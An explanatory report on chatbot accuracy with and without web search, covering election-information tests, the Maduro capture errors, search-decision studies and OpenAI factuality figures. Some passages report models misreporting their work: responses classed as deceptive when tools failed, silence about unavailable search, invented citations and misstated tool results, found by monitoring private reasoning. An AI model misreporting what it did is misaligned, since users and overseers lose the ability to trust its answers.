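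Reliable outlets can also spread a false story. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The airline denied the story, and flight records showed no such landing. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that six of eleven chatbots repeated the claim. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard scores at 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, had both published it, so a chatbot that searched only highly rated news sites could still have got this wrong.

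More fact-checking should help if the problem is missing coverage, but a published correction isn't always enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims. It received misinformation in response both before and after it had written about the material.

Switching search off could help show whether propaganda reached an answer through training data or search results. If a chatbot still repeated a Pravda story, the story was probably in its training data, unless the prompt itself had led the model to agree with it. If the error disappeared, the search results were the more likely source. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues ran this test.

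### The 2024 election test and its critics

Election questions are easier to grade because officials publish the rules and deadlines. In February 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, published a test of five models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Election officials and AI researchers judged more than half of the answers to voters' questions inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections*. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) reports that they also rated 13% as biased. When asked where to vote in the Philadelphia ZIP code 19121, Gemini replied that no voting precinct in the United States had that code.

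The testers used software that sent each question to all five APIs at once. Some of the companies dismissed the findings because the testers had used APIs, according to Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*. Anthropic and Meta said that the election safeguards in their chatbots didn't extend to their APIs.

Proof News then found examples of the API and app giving different answers. Asked whether climate change was a hoax, Claude answered through the API that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", but in the app it firmly rejected the idea. The companies were therefore right that an API answer could misrepresent the app. But these were single answers, and Anthropic updated the API while Proof News was writing the article, so different model versions could partly explain the discrepancy.

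OpenAI had said it would direct some voting questions to CanIVote.org, and Anthropic had announced a similar referral to TurboVote, a voter information service. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes six voting queries put to the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Neither app gave the promised referral. Anthropic had said only that its referral would start within "the next few weeks", so it may not have been running yet.

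Even a working referral doesn't change the answer. Anthropic said it was introducing a referral because it didn't train its model often enough to provide current information on particular elections. Unless the app can search, it has the same limitation as the API.

The CBS News test in June 2024 confirmed that the ChatGPT app could get voting rules wrong. The app said that North Carolina would accept a postal ballot up to three days after election day if it was postmarked in time, but the ballot had to arrive by 7:30 p.m. on election day. Days later, ChatGPT answered correctly on one computer and one phone but incorrectly on another phone.

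These tests show that both the apps and the APIs made mistakes about voting in 2024, and that their answers could differ. They don't show whether the apps were also wrong more than half the time, because nobody asked the apps the full set of questions.

### The 2026 election test

A similar dispute arose before the November 2026 midterms. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The test covered 151,872 answers about 63 races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

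NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave later deadlines than the real ones for registering online and by post in Michigan.

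Anthropic replied that the testers had used its API for part of the research, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal study. In its statement to NPR, Microsoft didn't dispute Copilot's result and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Even if Anthropic's objection is right, it wouldn't change the overall result much, because the other six products were wrong or outdated about 11% of the time, assuming each product got the same number of voting questions. It would mainly affect Claude's rank and the claim that Claude and Copilot together made three-quarters of the clear errors.

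The difference between the app and the API probably doesn't explain Claude's result unless the two had different access to search. With tools mostly off, Wang and colleagues found the API more accurate than the app by an average of only 3.4 points. Search could matter much more, because registration deadlines change and a model may have learned the rules for an earlier election. The nonprofit counted 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer, so most of the products must have been searching, but that average doesn't show that the testers had added search to their Claude API requests.

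*AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists among Anthropic's election safeguards a banner that sends Claude users to TurboVote and a measure that triggers web search for up-to-date information. The paper didn't test how well either works. If the API requests lacked search, Claude's text could have been less accurate than in the app. If they lacked only the banner, the text could have been just as wrong in the app, but users there would also have seen a link to reliable information.

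The nonprofit's reply only partly answers Anthropic's objection. If the web answers had about the same error rate, the objection doesn't invalidate Claude's score. But "comparable" could refer to the answers' length and style as well as their accuracy, and NPR gives no figures for the web version. Either side could settle this by publishing an error rate for the same questions in the app, collected in the same week.

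Another 2026 test was more favourable. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots avoided some of the obvious errors of earlier models, but still gave voters a less complete picture than state and local sources did. The two tests don't necessarily conflict, since an answer can leave out a necessary step without stating anything false. Nor can the whole fall from "more than half" inaccurate in 2024 to 13.9% in 2026 be credited to search, since the models, questions and graders had all changed.

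The companies now allow their chatbots to answer many election questions that Copilot and Gemini declined in 2024, but still set some limits. NPR asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI which candidates to vote for in New York, posing as voters with different political views. All five declined at first. When NPR said it was in a hurry and asked for a quick list of candidates who matched those views, all except Gemini provided one. The nonprofit's researchers call these "leaky refusals". Asking each question only once would have produced five refusals.

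## When apps search in real use, and what users see

An app that can search the web doesn't search for every question, so it may answer a question about today's news from training data more than a year old. Experiments that switch search on and off can measure what a search adds, but the accuracy users get also depends on whether the app searches.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett of the technology magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had caused confusion. Perplexity also denied the capture, adding that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

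Wired called the errors expected behaviour, because a model learns nothing after its training data ends. This training cutoff was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used.

The Tow Center disagreed in an article for CJR. On 5 January it asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time the app searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched. The center called this a product defect because OpenAI advertises search as the way to keep answers current.

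The two explanations are compatible. The training cutoff explains why a model that doesn't search gets the news wrong, but not why ChatGPT didn't search. Claude and Google's model also have cutoffs, and they answered correctly on the same day.

However, the Tow Center also ran its test two days later, when there was much more coverage to find and OpenAI had had time to change something. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that ChatGPT seemed to have been fixed within a couple of hours of Barrett's question, and he credits a patch by OpenAI. He gives no direct evidence of a patch, and an app that searches on only some tries would look the same. Someone would have had to ask the question many times within an hour and record whether ChatGPT searched each time to tell these explanations apart.

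In another test, which Republic World (2026) reported on 5 January, ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculation. Perplexity, Gemini and Grok all confirmed the capture.

To explain the error, a Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system spent less computing power on the question as a result, so the answer could have relied on old data. If that is right, the error began with a check on incoming questions, which a test of the underlying model alone would have missed.

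### How often apps search

No major developer seems to publish the share of questions that trigger a web search in its app. Mistral's *Browse the web with le Chat*, for example, says only that the app searches "when needed".

Controlled tests give only a rough idea of how often apps search in real use. In a multiple-choice test by Encarnación and colleagues, ChatGPT cited a source in just over half of its answers, even with search selected in the menu. It may have searched more often without citing anything. But few users ask multiple-choice questions, and most probably don't select search by hand.

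How often a chatbot searches also depends heavily on the model. In the API experiment by Amani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat for the same prompts.

In ChatGPT, a question that needs search may also go to a different model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software called a router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on how complex the question was and whether it seemed to need tools. The router was trained on signals such as users switching models by hand. Users who had reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models. A researcher who compared ChatGPT's answers with and without searches could therefore have been comparing two different models.

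A search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI tested this by disabling tools such as web browsing or making them return errors. It classed o3's responses as deceptive in 61% of these cases and gpt-5-thinking's in 11%. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as the newer GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention that search was unavailable.

### How well models judge when to search

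Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, used the API to measure how well four models decide when to search. The latest version of the study, with tests from August 2026, has 288 questions about facts that changed after the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search up to twice per question, and the prompt didn't encourage them to. Every question required a search, so an ideal model would have searched every time.

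The fourth column is calculated from Kale's figures. For the last column, separate software searched Google for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Searched | Right | Share of errors made without searching | Right when software always searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 40% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 23% | 85.3% |
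| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 28% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 18% | 88.1% |

The models searched the web to answer most of the questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. But most errors came after a search. Two reviewers examined a sample of these errors and found that the model had usually written a poor query or relied on outdated or weak pages. Only about 7% to 16% of the errors, depending on the model, came from mishandling good information it had found.

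Always searching Google raised accuracy by 19 to 25 percentage points. Missed searches can explain at most 12.5 of those points, so better queries or better results must account for much of the gain. Kale warns that this compares two complete set-ups and doesn't isolate the effect of the search engine's quality.

Another 783 questions were about facts from before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training. Haiku searched for 87% of them and GPT-5-mini for 78%, nearly as often as for the questions about current facts. Even so, both models chose fairly well when to search. In a separate run without search, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 94% of the questions that it later chose not to search for, but only 40% of those it did search for. The figures for Haiku were 79% and 36%. (These percentages are calculated from Kale's published counts, which contradict each other for the two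 larger models.) Searching corrected 295 of Haiku's wrong answers and made 33 of its right answers wrong.

These models seem better at detecting when they never learned a fact than when a fact they learned is out of date. That could also explain the Maduro error, because a model trained on data up to 2024 has a clear answer to who governs Venezuela.

Kale also had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 1, and concludes that having search available makes them overconfident. For GPT-5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.17 with search available. But GPT-5 got 90.7% of these questions right with search, so complete confidence in every answer would have produced a gap of only about 0.09. Either some of the gap comes from underconfidence or Kale calculated it on different answers, so the evidence for overconfidence is weak.

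### How missed searches change the error rate

An app's overall error rate depends on how often it searches and on how often it is wrong with and without a search. If it searches the web on a share *s* of questions, gets a share *a* of those wrong, and gets a share *b* of the rest wrong, its error rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

In this invented example, an app receives 1,000 questions, 400 of them about recent or obscure facts. It gets 10% of those 400 wrong if it searches and 50% wrong if it doesn't. The other 600 are about familiar facts, and it gets 5% of them wrong without searching.

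| Invented example | Wrong after a search | Wrong without a search | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for all 400 recent or obscure questions | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 7% |
| Misses 50 of those searches | 35 of 350 (10%) | 55 of 650 (8.5%) | 9% |
| Never searches | None | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 23% |

In the top row, *s* is 0.4, so the overall error rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%. Searching prevents 160 errors, but the app is still wrong twice as often when it searches because it does so on the harder questions. A researcher who only compared searched and unsearched answers in real conversations would wrongly conclude that searching makes answers less accurate.

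In the middle row, the app misses one in eight of the searches it needs, the same proportion that GPT-5-mini missed in Kale's test. This raises the number of errors from 70 to 90, although each search works as well as before. To calculate the app's overall error rate, a tester needs to know how often and for which questions the app searches, as well as its error rates with and without search.

### Error rates on real ChatGPT conversations

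OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives overall error rates for August 2025 on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a language model with web access look for major and minor factual errors in the responses.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
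| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions in ChatGPT at the time, so its 11.6% is a better guide than gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% to what a typical user saw. Responses from gpt-5-thinking had about 7.5 claims each, which works out at one wrong claim in every three responses. Fewer than one in 20 of them had a major error, so most of the errors were probably minor.

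"Browsing enabled" means only that the models could search. OpenAI doesn't report how often they did, so nobody can split these error rates by whether the model searched.

The grading is also uncertain. When people checked claims that the grading model had picked out, they agreed with its verdict 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates, because the same grader judged them all.

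OpenAI repeated this kind of test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had an error rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. This rate is probably the share of claims that were wrong. According to AIGazine, 0.8% of the model's claims across all topics were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses, about one in 17, had at least one major error.

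The blogger stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, cites a higher error rate of 10.9% from the news site Mashable and says the rate fell with browsing on. If the 5.8% is the rate with browsing, search roughly halved the errors on realistic prompts, but neither account is clear enough to be sure.

Results from different dates aren't comparable. AIGazine gives GPT-5 Thinking's error rates as 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August. The rate for claims fell by three-quarters while the rate for responses rose by half, so OpenAI had presumably changed the prompts, the grader or both. Settings also affect the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 30% fewer responses with errors than for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but with search on and maximum reasoning, which many app users don't get.

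OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The choice of conversations may also favour Astra. If Sol made some of the flagged errors, the test includes questions selected because Sol had failed them, but none selected because Astra had.

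Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements because the conversations are private, and OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts it draws from them. They can get the public question sets used in the GPT-5 card, along with OpenAI's grading instructions. Researchers can ask users to donate conversations, but donors may not be typical of ChatGPT's users.

Some measurements also rely on information that only the company has. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI classed it as deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. Deception here includes inventing citations and misreporting what a tool returned. OpenAI found these cases by monitoring the model's private reasoning, which users don't see in full. The published explanations can also be incomplete. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

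### Which answers people prefer

Users see an answer and its links, but usually not whether the links support the answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects which answers people prefer. They added a search section to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare AI models. Visitors typed any question, saw responses from two anonymous models with web search side by side, and could vote for the better one.

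Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the team collected 24,069 conversations with 13 models and 12,652 votes. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and wrote in about 70 languages. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or a summary of several sources, and the average prompt had 57 words, compared with 16 in SimpleQA. Benchmarks of short factual questions therefore cover only a small part of what these people wanted from search. But people who visit a website for comparing models aren't typical users, and the search section encouraged questions that need the web.

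Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to find out what made a response win. The model gives each response a score and predicts the chance that one beats another from the difference between their scores. If one response scores *d* higher than another, its odds of winning are *e* to the power *d*. The researchers then added features such as length and number of citations to see how much each was associated with winning.

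Longer responses and those with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. An increase of one unit in supporting citations, on the study's standardised scale, went with about 33% better odds of winning (coefficient 0.29). The same increase in irrelevant citations went with about 31% better odds (coefficient 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

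People seem to have favored responses for having links without checking them, which matters because audits find that many citations don't support the text. However, the study shows only a correlation, and people may have voted for responses with many irrelevant links because those responses were more thorough in other ways. Votes are also a noisy measure. When experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

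Voters also slightly favored responses that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about recent events. The votes don't measure whether the cited sources were accurate.

The team also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro with search on ordinary chat questions and without search in the search section.

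| Setting | Search preferred | No search preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, 544 votes | 143 (26%) | 156 (29%) | 245 (45%) |
| Search section, 315 votes | 126 (40%) | 90 (29%) | 99 (31%) |

In ordinary chat, people voted between the same model's answers with and without search, and the researchers hid the citations so that links couldn't influence the vote. There was no significant difference overall. People preferred the version with search for factual questions and leaned towards the one without it for editing and other work on a text they had supplied, though this second preference could be chance.

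In the search section, the version without search lost significantly more often than it won. Its opponents included other companies' models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of search. Even so, people preferred the version without search, or called a tie, in 60% of the votes. Some questions may not have needed the web, and people may also not have noticed when an answer was out of date.
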